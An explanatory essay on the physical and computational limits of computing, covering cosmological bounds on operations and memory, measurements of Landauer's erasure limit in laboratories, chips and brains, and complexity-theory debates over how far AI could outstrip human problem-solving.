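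Katz and Kotler propose using a quantum computer to test this picture. Simulating a quantum computer step by step on a classical one can take 2^n operations for n qubits, so a machine with about 806 reliable qubits could do something that such a universe would be too small to reproduce. Even if every event received information directly from every earlier event that could have affected it, 1,609 qubits would be enough. Plans for breaking RSA-2048, a common form of encryption, call for machines of roughly this size. Katz and Kotler admit that a hidden classical process might use a faster method, so success would be evidence against a classical universe, but not proof.

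A quantum computer like this would not violate the part-whole argument, because it would contain a tiny fraction of the universe's qubits and perform a tiny fraction of its quantum operations. Only a classical simulation of it would need more steps than a classical universe could perform in total.

### The horizon ahead

The accelerating expansion of the universe probably limits how much a civilisation could ever compute, however long it waits, even though Lloyd's total grows with the square of the universe's age. Observations in the late 1990s indicated that galaxies are moving apart faster and faster, and cosmologists attribute this to dark energy. In the simplest version, dark energy is a cosmological constant, written Λ, whose density stays the same as space expands. In that case, galaxies beyond a certain distance are receding so fast that no signal sent from them now will ever reach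 us.

In *Your yearly dose of is-the-universe-a-simulation*, Aaronson puts this distance at about 20 billion light years. Quantum gravity suggests that a region can hold at most about 10^69 qubits per square metre of its surface. A sphere of that radius has a surface area of 4.5 × 10^53 square metres, so the observable universe can hold at most a few times 10^122 qubits.

The surface limit comes from thought experiments about black holes. Dropping an object into a black hole removes its entropy from view, but under the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy cannot fall. The black hole must therefore gain at least as much entropy as the object had. A black hole's entropy depends on its area, so this limits how much entropy the object could have had. Aaronson has some confidence in the result because it would cover unknown particles and even space itself, but he says the maximum may be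 extremely loose. The limit does not mean that anyone could build a memory of 10^122 qubits.

Bousso, in *Positive Vacuum Energy and the N-bound*, argues for the same limit more generally. In units where the Planck length and similar constants equal 1, the total entropy that anyone can observe is at most 3π/Λ, or about 10^122. He counts only what lies in a "causal diamond", the region that an experiment can influence after it starts and still receive signals from before it ends. For example, astronomers who study the early universe get their information from photons entering their telescopes now, so only those photons count, however large the region they came from.

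The number 10^122 therefore appears twice, as the number of past operations and as the limit on future memory. The match is partly a coincidence of timing. The first figure depends on the universe's age and the second on the distance to the horizon, and these two scales are similar now because dark energy came to dominate fairly recently. When the universe was a tenth of its present age, the number of past operations was about 100 times smaller, while the limit from dark energy was the same.

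Whether anyone could use so much capacity is another matter. Krauss and Starkman (2004), in *Universal Limits on Computation*, calculate how much energy one civilisation could collect for a central computer:

1. The civilisation sends out self-copying machines in every direction at nearly the speed of light.
2. The machines turn the matter they meet into radiation, for instance by making tiny black holes that evaporate, and beam it home.
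3. A beam can get home only if the machines collected the matter from within half the distance to the horizon. That is an eighth of the volume.
4. Expansion stretches the radiation on its way back, so on average only an eighth of its energy arrives.

The central computer receives 1/64 of the energy of the matter within the horizon, about 3.5 × 10^67 joules. A universe with constant dark energy has a minimum temperature of roughly 3 × 10^-30 kelvin, because the horizon gives off faint radiation. By the Landauer limit, erasing a bit at that temperature takes at least 2.6 × 10^-53 joules, so the computer has enough energy to erase about 1.35 × 10^120 bits.

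The machines could instead compute where they are and send home only the answers. This avoids the loss of energy in transit, but each machine has only a limited time before it loses contact, and the total computation is about a sixth as much. If dark energy grew stronger with time, the limits would be much tighter and computing in place would work better.

Krauss and Starkman conclude that Moore's law, the doubling of computing power every 18 months to two years, cannot last more than 600 years, and Lloyd gives the same figure. The limit is 600 years because 400 doublings at 18 months each take that long and multiply computing power by 10^120. The calculation does not account for anything that might stop the doubling earlier.

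### Endless thought on finite energy

Before astronomers discovered that the universe's expansion is accelerating, Dyson (1979) argued in *TIME WITHOUT END* that life and communication could continue forever in an expanding universe on a finite supply of energy. His main assumption is a scaling law under which a creature rebuilt to run at half the temperature would have the same thoughts at half the speed. Its rate of energy use would fall with the square of the temperature, so a colder creature would have more thoughts per joule.

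Cooling down is not enough, because the rate at which a body can radiate heat falls with the cube of its temperature, faster than the rate at which the creature produces heat. Below a certain temperature, the creature could not get rid of its waste heat. Dyson's solution is for it to hibernate, thinking only part of the time and continuing to cool while it sleeps.

In one of his schedules, both the temperature and the fraction of time awake fall as t^(-3/8). When the universe is 256 times its present age, a society on this schedule runs at an eighth of its original temperature, is awake an eighth of the time and uses energy at 1/512 of its original rate. Its accumulated experience grows without limit, as the fourth root of time, but its total energy use is finite. A society as complex as present-day humanity would need only as much energy in total as the Sun radiates in a few hours.

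In their reply, *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, Krauss and Starkman begin with dark energy. If it gives the universe a minimum temperature, each thought requires a minimum amount of energy, so a finite supply of energy allows only a finite number of thoughts. They also argue that the plan fails without dark energy. It needs an alarm clock to wake the sleepers, but any clock uses some energy and will eventually break. A finite machine also has only finitely many states, and when the temperature drops far below the energy needed to move between them, the machine gets stuck in its lowest-energy states.

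Reversible computing avoids the Landauer limit by not erasing bits, but a machine with finite memory must eventually either erase data to make room for more or repeat itself.

Dyson (2001), in *IS LIFE ANALOG OR DIGITAL?*, accepted the point about frozen states for digital life but not for analog life, which would use quantities that vary continuously. He imagined a cloud of dust grains that thinks using electric and magnetic forces. The cloud expands as it cools, giving each grain more possible states, so there is no fixed energy gap to freeze it. However, a cloud that grows forever cannot stay within a fixed horizon. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) reports, citing Dyson, that his scenario does not work if the universe's expansion keeps accelerating.

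### Waiting for a colder universe

A minimum temperature rules out endless computation, but a civilisation might still compute more by waiting for the universe to cool. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, suggest that we may see no aliens because advanced civilisations are aestivating, as some animals do to sleep through a hot summer. The Landauer limit is proportional to temperature, and the cosmic background radiation will cool from about 3 kelvin to 2.67 × 10^-30 kelvin in about 1.4 trillion years. A joule would then erase about 10^30 times as many bits as it does now. By this estimate, the mass of the Earth, saved until then, could power more computation than the observable universe could today.

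A civilisation would gain less than the full factor, because its own waste heat would keep it warmer than its surroundings. Sandberg and colleagues consider one that burns all the ordinary matter in a supercluster of galaxies. If it used the energy within 10^33 years, its temperature would be 7.6 millionths of a kelvin. They say it would perform 10^80 erasures, but their figures for power, temperature and time imply about 10^90. Near the final temperature it could perform 10^115, pausing for about 10^17 years after each one.

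Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that the factor of 10^30 comes from a hidden assumption by Sandberg and colleagues that the background radiation is the only place to dump the entropy from erased bits. But the present universe is full of other things that can absorb it, because they are not yet in equilibrium with one another.

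Suppose a civilisation has two blocks of metal, one at 300 kelvin and one at 100, and each takes one joule to warm by one kelvin. It can use the heat flowing from the hot block to the cold one to run an engine that erases bits, putting their entropy into the blocks. When both blocks reach 200 kelvin, their total entropy has risen by 0.29 joules per kelvin, enough to erase 3 × 10^22 bits. The temperature of the sky does not affect this calculation, so waiting for it to cool would not have increased the number.

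The civilisation uses up negentropy, the difference between a system's actual entropy and its maximum possible entropy. One bit of negentropy can erase one bit of memory, whenever it is used. Waiting helps only after the civilisation has controlled all the matter it can reach and used up every difference like the one between the blocks. Until then it has a reason to act quickly, because uncontrolled matter, such as burning stars, is wasting negentropy.

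This is a strong objection to the aestivation hypothesis, though Bennett and colleagues admit that their own model leaves out some features of an expanding universe. The objection does not undermine Krauss and Starkman's 10^120 bits as a maximum. Dumping all the energy at the lowest possible temperature creates the most entropy, so no other schedule for using the same energy could erase more bits.

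### How firm the figures are

| Figure | What it limits | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 10^120 to 10^122 ops | Computation since the big bang | Measured age and density, well-tested quantum mechanics, and the assumption that each op needs a distinguishable state |
| 10^90 to 10^92 bits | Memory in matter and radiation | Measured age and density, and standard thermodynamics |
| 10^120 to 10^122 bits | Memory including gravity | The holographic principle, which no experiment has tested |
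| 1.35 × 10^120 bits | Future processing at one place | Constant dark energy, and horizon radiation that nobody has detected |
| A factor of 10^30 | Gain from waiting | The Landauer limit, and the doubtful assumption that entropy can go only into the background radiation |

The part-whole argument also assumes that the universe's totals are finite. These figures support that assumption only for the region we can observe or reach. Space may continue forever beyond it, and *The universe as quantum computer* (2013) leaves open whether the universe's supply of qubits is unlimited. This makes no difference for machines built so far, because nothing beyond the particle horizon can have affected them. Future machines will each have only a finite region to use if dark energy stays constant, but that region could grow without limit if dark energy fades away. Whether the total computation a machine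 could do in its lifetime must still be finite in that case depends on the disputed arguments between Dyson and his critics.

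## Measured energy costs of computing in laboratories, chips and brains

Although nobody can check Lloyd's totals by building a computer that reaches them, physicists can measure the least energy that a single step of a computation requires and compare it with what chips and brains use. Erasing a bit is the step with a firm minimum energy requirement.

### Why erasing a bit releases heat

Picture a microscopic bead that sits in one of two wells with a barrier between them. The left well means 0 and the right well means 1. Erasing this one-bit memory means moving the bead to the right well wherever it started, so that nobody can tell afterwards what the bit was. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that this must release heat:

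1. Before the erasure, the bead is equally likely to be in either well, so its entropy is k ln 2.
2. Afterwards there is only one possible state, which has an entropy of zero.
3. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2.
4. Surroundings at temperature T gain an entropy of Q/T when they absorb heat Q. Therefore Q is at least kT ln 2.

This minimum, the Landauer limit, is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature (300 kelvin). Experimenters usually give such energies as multiples of kT, the energy scale of random thermal motion. In those units the limit is ln 2, or about 0.69.

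The limit applies to the average over many erasures. A single erasure can release less heat if random collisions push the bead the right way. Unreliable erasure also has a lower minimum, because it leaves some uncertainty about the bit. If the bead ends up in the right well with probability r, the minimum average heat is kT[ln 2 + r ln r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r)]. This is 0.37 kT for an erasure that works 90% of the time. It is zero at 50%, because the bead is then equally likely to be in either well and nothing has been erased.

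### Fifty years from theory to test

The heat from one erasure is far too small for any thermometer to measure. Experimenters instead filmed a particle and calculated the heat from the forces on it and the distance it moved.

Bérut, Arakelyan and colleagues (2012) ran the first test in *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle linking information and thermodynamics*. They held a glass bead, two thousandths of a millimetre wide, in water with a laser that jumped between two spots 10,000 times a second, so the bead behaved as if there were two steady wells. The well it occupied represented one bit. To erase the bit, they lowered the barrier between the wells from more than 8 kT to 2.2 kT, pushed the bead towards the chosen well with a slowly growing force, and raised the barrier again. The bead reached the chosen well in at most about 95% of runs. The average heat, measured over more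 than 600 cycles, fell towards the Landauer limit as the cycles became longer.

The comparison with kT ln 2 needed a correction because some erasures failed. *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer, 2014) reports complete erasure. A camera located a much smaller particle every hundredth of a second, and a computer then set the voltages that pushed it, so that it moved as if in two wells separated by a barrier of 13 kT. The work of erasure, extrapolated to infinitely slow cycles, was 0.71 ± 0.03 kT.

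They also ran a control that raised and lowered the barrier in the same way but did not tilt the wells. The particle could end up in either well, so the number of possible states did not shrink. The control took only 0.05 kT, again with an uncertainty of 0.03. It is the most persuasive part of the experiment because it shows that the energy is needed to reduce the number of states, not to move the barrier.

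The two wells in these experiments were alike. Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2016), in *Erasure without Work in an Asymmetric Double-Well Potential*, made them different and found that erasure could take less than kT ln 2 of work on average. This is consistent with the second law of thermodynamics because a bead that moves into a roomier well has more possible positions there, and this gain in entropy offsets part of the entropy lost in erasure. Storing the other value later requires forcing the bead back into the smaller well, which takes the work that was saved.

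Beads in water are impractical as computer parts, so Hong, Lambson and colleagues tested magnets less than 100 nanometres across in *Experimental test of Landauer's principle in single-bit operations on nanomagnetic memory bits* (2016). To erase the bits, they used magnetic fields to remove the barrier between "up" and "down" and then drive every magnet to the same value. Five trials at room temperature averaged (6.1 ± 1.4) × 10^-21 joules, about twice the limit. They attribute most of the excess to small misalignments between the magnets. Their figure excludes the energy needed to produce the magnetic fields, just as the earlier figures exclude the energy used by the cameras and computers.

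Erasing a quantum bit can take more energy than erasing a classical one. In *Single-atom demonstration of quantum Landauer principle*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2018) stored a bit in one calcium ion and used the ion's vibration as the surroundings that absorbed the heat. Such small surroundings change noticeably when they absorb energy, and they stay correlated with the bit. Both effects raised the energy needed above the classical minimum, and the difference grew as the ion became colder. In *Experimentally probing Landauer's principle in the quantum many-body regime*, Aimet, Tajik and colleagues (2024) separated two clouds of ultracold rubidium atoms and tracked how energy and information spread between parts of the system. The results matched the general theory from which Landauer's limit follows.

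The most recent erasure experiment is about speed. Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026), in *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure*, used a tiny beam that vibrates 1,090 times a second, with electric forces creating the two wells. The beam matches the limit to within 1% when an erasure takes about a fifth of a second. For somewhat faster erasures, the work is roughly

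(0.69 + 4.2/n) kT,

where n is the number of vibrations the erasure lasts. With 20 vibrations, or 18 milliseconds, this is 0.90 kT, about 30% above the limit.

If an erasure lasts less than about two vibrations, the beam has no time to pass its heat to the air. It warms up, and even an ideal erasure then needs about 1 kT. Barros and colleagues trained a neural network in simulation to find better ways of moving the wells. For an erasure lasting a single vibration, the method it found took a quarter of the work of the basic method and rarely failed.

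A widely reported result from autumn 2026 is weaker evidence than the headlines suggested. Physicists at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem stored a bit in the position of a superconducting vortex, a tiny whirlpool of electric current, at 4.2 kelvin, and put its energy use at about five times the Landauer limit. According to TechRadar's *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics*, they rocked the vortex back and forth continuously and used simulations to estimate how much energy a working bit would use. They did not measure an erasure. One of the paper's three reviewers opposed publication.

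The energy used for cooling also counts. Five times the limit at 4.2 kelvin is 2 × 10^-22 joules, well below the room-temperature limit. But even a perfect refrigerator needs about 70 joules of work to move one joule of heat from 4.2 kelvin to a room at 300 kelvin. Including that work brings the total to 1.4 × 10^-20 joules, five times the room-temperature limit.

### Timing a single atom

Physicists have also tested the quantum speed limits behind Lloyd's figures. In *Observing crossover between quantum speed limits* (2021), Gal Ness and colleagues set a single atom moving in a trap made of light and measured how quickly its state diverged from the starting state. The atom stayed within both the Margolus-Levitin limit and a second limit, which depends on the spread of the atom's energy. In some runs the second limit was stricter throughout, while in others the Margolus-Levitin limit became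 stricter at later times.

*Natural Intelligence*, by Lloyd and Michele Reilly, goes further, stating that existing quantum computers reach these bounds. The claim is reasonable if it counts only the energy of the interaction that flips a qubit, but no experiment has come anywhere near the speed of Lloyd's one-kilogram computer.

### Computing without erasing

Ordinary logic often erases information. An AND gate outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1, and otherwise 0. An output of 0 could have come from three pairs of inputs, so the gate has lost information. If all four pairs are equally likely, it loses 1.19 bits on average, and by the Landauer limit it must release at least 0.82 kT of heat.

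A reversible gate keeps enough information to recover its inputs. One example has three bits and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends as the AND of the other two, and running the gate again restores the original values. No information disappears, so the Landauer limit sets no minimum for the step. Storing all the intermediate results would eventually fill the memory, but in 1973 Charles Bennett showed how to clear them without erasing them:

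1. Run the program with reversible gates and keep every intermediate result.
2. Copy the answer into blank memory.
3. Run the program backwards, which returns all the intermediate bits to their blank state.

A calculation with a million intermediate bits and a 64-bit answer then has to erase only 64 bits, and only when someone no longer needs the answer. This takes about twice as many steps and a lot of memory. The blank memory for the answer is also a resource. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, show that a system supplied with free blank memory could record information while releasing almost no heat itself, because the energy to blank that memory has already been spent elsewhere.

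Laboratory measurements support the theory. The review *Landauer Bound in the Context of Minimal Physical Principles* describes an experiment in which a reversible operation on a bit with an energy of 30 kT lost only 0.01 kT, about a seventieth of the Landauer limit.

Working chips are much further from it. In August 2025, the London company Vaire Computing tested a chip called Ice River. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that the chip drew about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation. The chip combines reversible logic with voltages that rise and fall gradually. Suddenly charging a circuit of capacitance C to a voltage V through a resistance R wastes ½CV² as heat. Spreading the charging over a time t much longer than RC wastes only about (RC/t) × CV². If t is ten times RC, the loss is about a fifth as large. The circuit can then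 return most of its stored energy to the power supply for the next step.

Nearly all of Ice River's energy saving must come from this gentler charging, because Landauer heat is a negligible part of the energy present chips use. The logic still has to be reversible, because a circuit that can no longer recover its earlier values cannot return the charge smoothly.

Vaire's co-founder Hannah Earley told eeNews Europe that the company had deliberately limited the logic in its test circuits to basic parts such as adders, and would concentrate on logic in its second chip. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives a speed of 500 megahertz, several times slower than an ordinary processor. Using more chips can make up for the lost speed, but that costs more. In September 2026, t3n's *Chips mit recycelter Energie* (2026) still described Vaire's component as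 promising but in need of further demonstrations. Vaire says on its website that it believes all computation will be reversible in 15 years, but a 30% saving on simple circuits is weak evidence for that.

### Energy per FLOP

Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, performs about 10^15 16-bit FLOP per second on 700 watts, or 7 × 10^-13 joules per FLOP. Its successor, the B200, performs about 2.25 × 10^15 per second on 1,000 watts, or 4.4 × 10^-13 joules per FLOP. These figures assume peak speed. Chips often wait for data during training, and the magazine Asterisk estimated that developers achieve 30 to 75% of peak speed, so each useful FLOP takes more energy.

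The B200's energy per FLOP is about 150 million times the Landauer limit for one bit, but one FLOP takes thousands of elementary operations. At Reilly and Lloyd's figure of 10^-16 joules per transistor operation, that energy is enough for about 4,400 operations, each using 35,000 times the limit. Other published ratios are lower. Bérut and colleagues wrote in 2012 that silicon circuits used about 1,000 times the limit per logic operation, and cited predictions, which now look much too optimistic, that they would reach the limit within a couple of decades.

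Conventional chips will probably stop improving well before they reach the Landauer limit. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu added up the minimum energy needed to switch transistors, charge the wires between them and cover leaking current. Their central estimate for the best possible chip of the present type is 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule, which is about 200 times as efficient as processors at the time. Each operation would still use about 74,000 times the Landauer limit for one bit.

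IO+'s *New computer architecture aims to make AI more energy-efficient* (2026) describes a proposal from the company Extropic and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for a computer that generates random samples from thermal noise, which ordinary chips use energy to suppress. The designers say it could make some AI computations up to 10,000 times more efficient, but they have only simulated it.

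### What a brain does with 20 watts

At body temperature, the Landauer limit is 3.0 × 10^-21 joules per bit erased, so a brain using 20 watts could erase at most 6.7 × 10^21 bits per second. Nobody knows how to count the bits a brain actually erases, so how close it comes to that maximum is unknown.

Estimates of the brain's computing speed vary widely. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith estimated that 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross the brain's synapses each second and allowed 1 to 100 FLOP for each, for a total of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second would be enough to match the brain's performance with the right software. He used the Landauer calculation as an upper bound.

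*Natural Intelligence* (2025) gives several newer figures, which differ because they count different events. If each event erased one bit, the brain's distance from the limit would be:

| What counts as one erasure | Events per second | Energy used, as a multiple of the Landauer limit |
|---|---|---|
| A bit of information in the neurons' firing patterns | A few times 10^12 | About 2 billion |
| A neuron or synapse firing | 10^15 to 10^18 | 7,000 to 7 million |
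| A signalling molecule attaching to its receptor | 10^19 | About 700 |

The last row assumes that each of 10^11 neurons fires ten times a second, and that each firing releases 10,000 molecules at each of 1,000 synapses. It counts every molecule as a separate erasure, which is generous because the 10,000 molecules at a synapse mostly convey the same message, that the neuron has fired.

The brain looks far less efficient if we count only what a person learns. The 3,500 kilowatt-hours a brain uses in 20 years could erase about 4 × 10^30 bits at the limit. Even if an adult had stored 10^15 bits of knowledge, probably an overestimate, the brain would have used about 4 × 10^15 times the minimum energy.

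### Is the brain close to the limit?

Jacob Cannell argued in *Brain Efficiency*, a 2022 LessWrong post, that the brain is within roughly a factor of ten of the practical limits for a computer that erases information. His limit is higher than 0.69 kT per step because he held that a reliable bit needs an energy barrier of many kT, and that each reliable operation must use about that much. He also assigned a minimum energy to each nanometre a bit travels along a wire, and argued that much of the brain's energy goes to moving signals. On these assumptions, the minimum energy for a synapse, which does roughly the work of a low-precision multiplication, is not far below what it actually uses.

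Critics on the forum replied that neither energy requirement is fundamental. The erasure experiments support them on the first. The barriers were 13 kT for Jun and colleagues' particle and 12.5 kT for the vibrating beam, yet slow erasure dissipated only about 0.7 kT in each. Raising a barrier takes energy, but a slow enough process recovers nearly all of it. The need to work slowly does not explain the brain's consumption either, because the beam came within 30% of the limit in 18 milliseconds, and neurons also work in milliseconds. Losses in wires depend on the wires' material and shape and on the signal's speed, so the energy needed to send a pulse along a nerve fibre is not a minimum for every possible machine.

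Cannell's case is stronger as a claim about engineering. Neither neurons nor ordinary chips recover the energy in their barriers, and a machine that doesn't will keep dissipating well over 0.69 kT. But this limit applies only to machines built that way, so it is much weaker than a limit set by thermodynamics.

### Why brains cannot simply grow

Neurons seem to be near some limits of their own, which the journalist Douglas Fox describes in Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*. Nerve fibres carry pulses by opening and closing protein valves called ion channels, and random thermal motion sometimes opens one. A thick fibre has so many channels that one accidental opening makes no difference, but in a fibre about 150 to 200 nanometres wide it can set off a false pulse. The brain's thinnest fibres probably already produce about six false pulses a second, and slightly thinner ones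 would produce more than 100.

Making the brain bigger brings other problems. Signals have further to travel, and they take more than 100 times as long to cross an elephant's brain as a honeybee's. Thicker fibres only partly make up for the extra distance, because doubling a fibre's width doubles its energy use but speeds up its pulses by only about 40%. Wiring also takes up a larger share of the volume as brains grow.

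Primates avoid part of this problem because most of their neurons stay small as the brain grows. According to *The Physical Limits to Genius*, Scientific American's updated version of the article, a rodent with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human has, would need a 45-kilogram brain. Food is another constraint. The human brain makes up 2% of the body's weight but uses 20% of its energy at rest. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel thinks our ancestors could get enough energy to support such a brain only after they learned to cook.

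This evidence doesn't establish a fixed maximum on intelligence, even for neurons. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin expects diminishing returns, not a hard limit like the speed of light. Machines don't use ion channels, and their designers can start again with different materials, which evolution cannot do. The evidence therefore suggests that human brains may not improve much through evolution, but it gives no reason to expect other systems to stop at the same level.

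### The computing done by living things

Lloyd and Reilly wrote *Natural Intelligence* partly in reply to a paper by the physicist Philip Kurian, *Computational capacity of life in relation to the universe* (2025). According to their reply, Kurian's lower estimate of how much computing life has done counts flashes of light that protein fibres in cells might emit together. His upper estimate assumes that living things use all the energy in their mass, mc², for computing. Lloyd and Reilly count chemical changes instead, and their total of 10^50 to 10^52 is about ten orders of magnitude above the lower estimate and eight to ten below the upper one. More precise measurements would not close these gaps, because Kurian and Lloyd and Reilly count different things.

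They also estimate that one person's cells perform 10^20 to 10^22 chemical operations a second, about as many as the logical operations performed by all the world's computers. They divide 1 to 10% of the body's 100 watts by 0.1 to 1 electronvolt per operation (an electronvolt is 1.6 × 10^-19 joules). Those inputs give about 6 × 10^18 to 6 × 10^20 operations a second, less than a tenth of their estimate.

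The paper's comparison of data centres with food is even less accurate. It puts data centres in the United States at about half a terawatt, ten times the energy in the population's food, but half a terawatt is roughly the average electricity consumption of the whole country. The government-funded study the paper cites estimates that data centres used 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, an average of 20 gigawatts, which is less than the 34 gigawatts in the food.

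Even with correct totals, we could not compare abilities, because breaking a chemical bond in the liver helps keep a person alive but does not help them do arithmetic.

### Efficient is not the same as capable

The most energy-efficient memories in these experiments are among the least capable computers. Bérut and colleagues' bead came close to the Landauer limit, but it stored only one bit and took many seconds to erase it. A B200 chip uses tens of thousands of times the limit for each elementary operation, yet it can run AI systems that write software.

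If Cannell is right that the brain is nearly as efficient as any practical machine can be, no machine could do much more of the same kind of processing on 20 watts, but machines can use more power. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts uses as much power as five million brains. Even if its hardware were a thousand times less efficient than neurons, it could do as much processing as 5,000 brains. How much ability that would add depends on how quickly the problems it faces become harder.

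## What more computing power buys on hard problems

On some problems, even an enormous increase in computing power makes little difference. Omohundro (2014), in *The Whole Universe Can’t Search 500 Bits*, shows this using Lloyd's total of 10^122 operations for the whole universe since the big bang. A 500-bit secret key has 2^500, or about 3 × 10^150, possible values. Someone who can only test guesses has to try the values one at a time. At one operation per guess, 10^122 operations would cover about one value in 3 × 10^28.

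Omohundro concludes that such keys would be secure against any superintelligence that had to find them by brute force, even if it used the whole universe as a quantum computer. This is true of conventional search but not of quantum search, because Grover's algorithm, published in 1996, needs only about 2^250 steps, or 10^75, which is well within Lloyd's total. With a 1,000-bit key, even Grover's algorithm would need more steps than that total.

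Each extra bit doubles a conventional search, so a computer a million times faster can handle a key only 20 bits longer in the same time. Other kinds of problem repay extra computing power much better:

| Steps for a problem of size n | Example | What a million times more computing power allows |
|---|---|---|
| n | Finding the largest number in a list | A list 1,000,000 times as long |
| n² | Comparing every pair of items in a list | A list 1,000 times as long |
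| n³ | Multiplying two n-by-n grids of numbers by the school method | Grids 100 times as wide |
| 2^n | Trying every key of n bits | A key 20 bits longer |

### Finding an answer and checking one

Complexity theorists classify problems by this kind of growth. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. The class NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. "Is there a round trip through these towns shorter than 1,000 kilometres?" is in NP because a computer can quickly check a proposed route by confirming that it visits every town and adding up the distances.

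Every problem in P is also in NP. The P versus NP question is whether every problem in NP is also in P. It was still open in December 2026, though most experts expect the answer to be no. The round-trip question, or travelling salesman problem, is one of the hardest in NP, in the sense that a polynomial-time method for all maps would provide one for every other NP problem. Problems at least this hard are called NP-hard. If P and NP differ, any exact method for an NP-hard problem must take more than polynomial time on some inputs, but those may not be the inputs people care about.

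Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes the search for the shortest round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden. The number of possible trips has nearly 99,000 digits, so a computer the size of the universe could not have tried them all. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a route 855,597 units long. By June, researchers had shown that no route could be shorter than 855,528 units, so his was at most a hundredth of one per cent too long. In May 2004 they proved that Helsgaun's route was the shortest. The whole computation took the equivalent of 85 years on one computer. Their methods avoided brute force by ruling out enormous numbers of routes at a time, as most practical problem-solving does.

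### Whether complexity keeps AI near the human level

The writer Ramez Naam and the technologist Nathan Myhrvold have both used computational complexity to argue that AI has less room to pull ahead than people fear. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, sets out the reasoning in steps:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent faces are NP-hard or harder.
2. Nobody can solve such problems except at small sizes.
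3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger problems than the others.
4. Solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards have only small long-term consequences.
6. An AI that became the best agent would therefore make little difference.

This would support claim (c), that nothing exceeds human minds by much in degree, except that machines play chess and Go far better than any person. Both games are among Myhrvold's own examples, and both are at least as hard as anything in NP when generalized to boards of any size.

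The hardness results concern exact answers in the worst case. A good approximation is often enough, and by 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities around the world that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible. Typical cases can also be much easier than the worst case. Logistics companies plan deliveries with methods that would fail on some carefully constructed maps but work on the real maps they use.

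An agent can also change the problem to an easier one. A warehouse robot that recognises objects poorly can follow markers on the floor. Intelligence agencies that want to read encrypted messages rarely search for the key, because they can steal it or exploit a bug in the software. Even a 500-bit key, which a computer using the whole universe could not find by brute force, does not protect a message on a computer that someone has tampered with.

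Premise 3 is true of brute-force search, where a million times more computing power adds only about 20 bits to the size of problem that can be solved, but false for problems whose difficulty grows as n² or n³. Complexity classes also leave out constant factors. Carefully optimised code on specialised chips can run several orders of magnitude faster than careless code, so two agents can face the same growth in difficulty while one solves far larger problems.

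Small advantages on a task can also have large results. A chess program that detects a trap one move before its opponent can win most of their games. Advantages may compound too. A company that grows 1% a month faster than a rival of the same size will be more than three times as large after ten years. Such gains don't always last, because rivals copy successful methods and markets fill up, but premise 5 requires them to be small every time.

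Naam applies the argument to machines that design better machines. If the difficulty of designing a mind grows as the square of its intelligence, he writes, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. That figure doesn't follow from his starting point, in which a team of intelligence 1 has designed a mind of intelligence 2. That design took 2² = 4 units of work. The new AI can do twice as much work in the same time, or 8 units, so it can design a mind of intelligence √8 = 2.83. The next two generations reach 3.36 and 3.67, and later ones level off near 4.

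This is still a ceiling, as Naam acknowledges in his second article on the subject, but it assumes that each generation has the same hardware. If the hardware doubles with each generation, the sequence is 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. Nobody has measured how the difficulty of designing a mind depends on its intelligence, so neither sequence is a forecast.

*Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes a more basic objection from Aaronson. A proof that P and NP differ would establish a limit on all conventional digital computation, and probably on brains too. To outdo people, machines would only need better imperfect methods than people use, not fast solutions to every NP problem.

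Approximation does not always help. In October 2026 an OpenAI model proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns lists of simple equations such as "x minus y leaves remainder 3 when divided by p". Dana Moshkovitz's abstract, in the post *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz* (Aaronson, 2026), explains that even when some choice of values satisfies 99% of the equations, finding values that satisfy just 1% is NP-hard. For some problems, a very poor answer can be as hard to find as a nearly perfect one. This too is a worst-case result, and it also applies to people who try to solve the equations.

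### Is it intractable to build a human-like AI?

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues apply complexity theory to the task of building an AI. They imagine an engineer working under ideal conditions, including a perfect source of examples of how people behave in different situations. The engineer's learning method has to produce a program of limited length that behaves as a person might, but the program only needs to do so slightly more often than chance.

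They prove that no method can reliably do this in polynomial time, under a standard assumption close to P ≠ NP. Such a method could also distinguish data that some short program fits perfectly from data that no short program fits noticeably better than chance, which is an NP-hard problem. They conclude that learning human-like intelligence from data is intractable, and that existing systems therefore cannot be close to human-like intelligence.

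In a reply titled *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024), Michael Guerzhoy points out that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about the data. The proof requires a learning method to work for any pattern of situations and behaviours, including patterns constructed to hide a hard puzzle, whereas human behaviour is one particular pattern. A repaired proof would have to define "human-like" precisely, show that human-like behaviour is hard to learn, and account for each learning method being better at finding some patterns than others.

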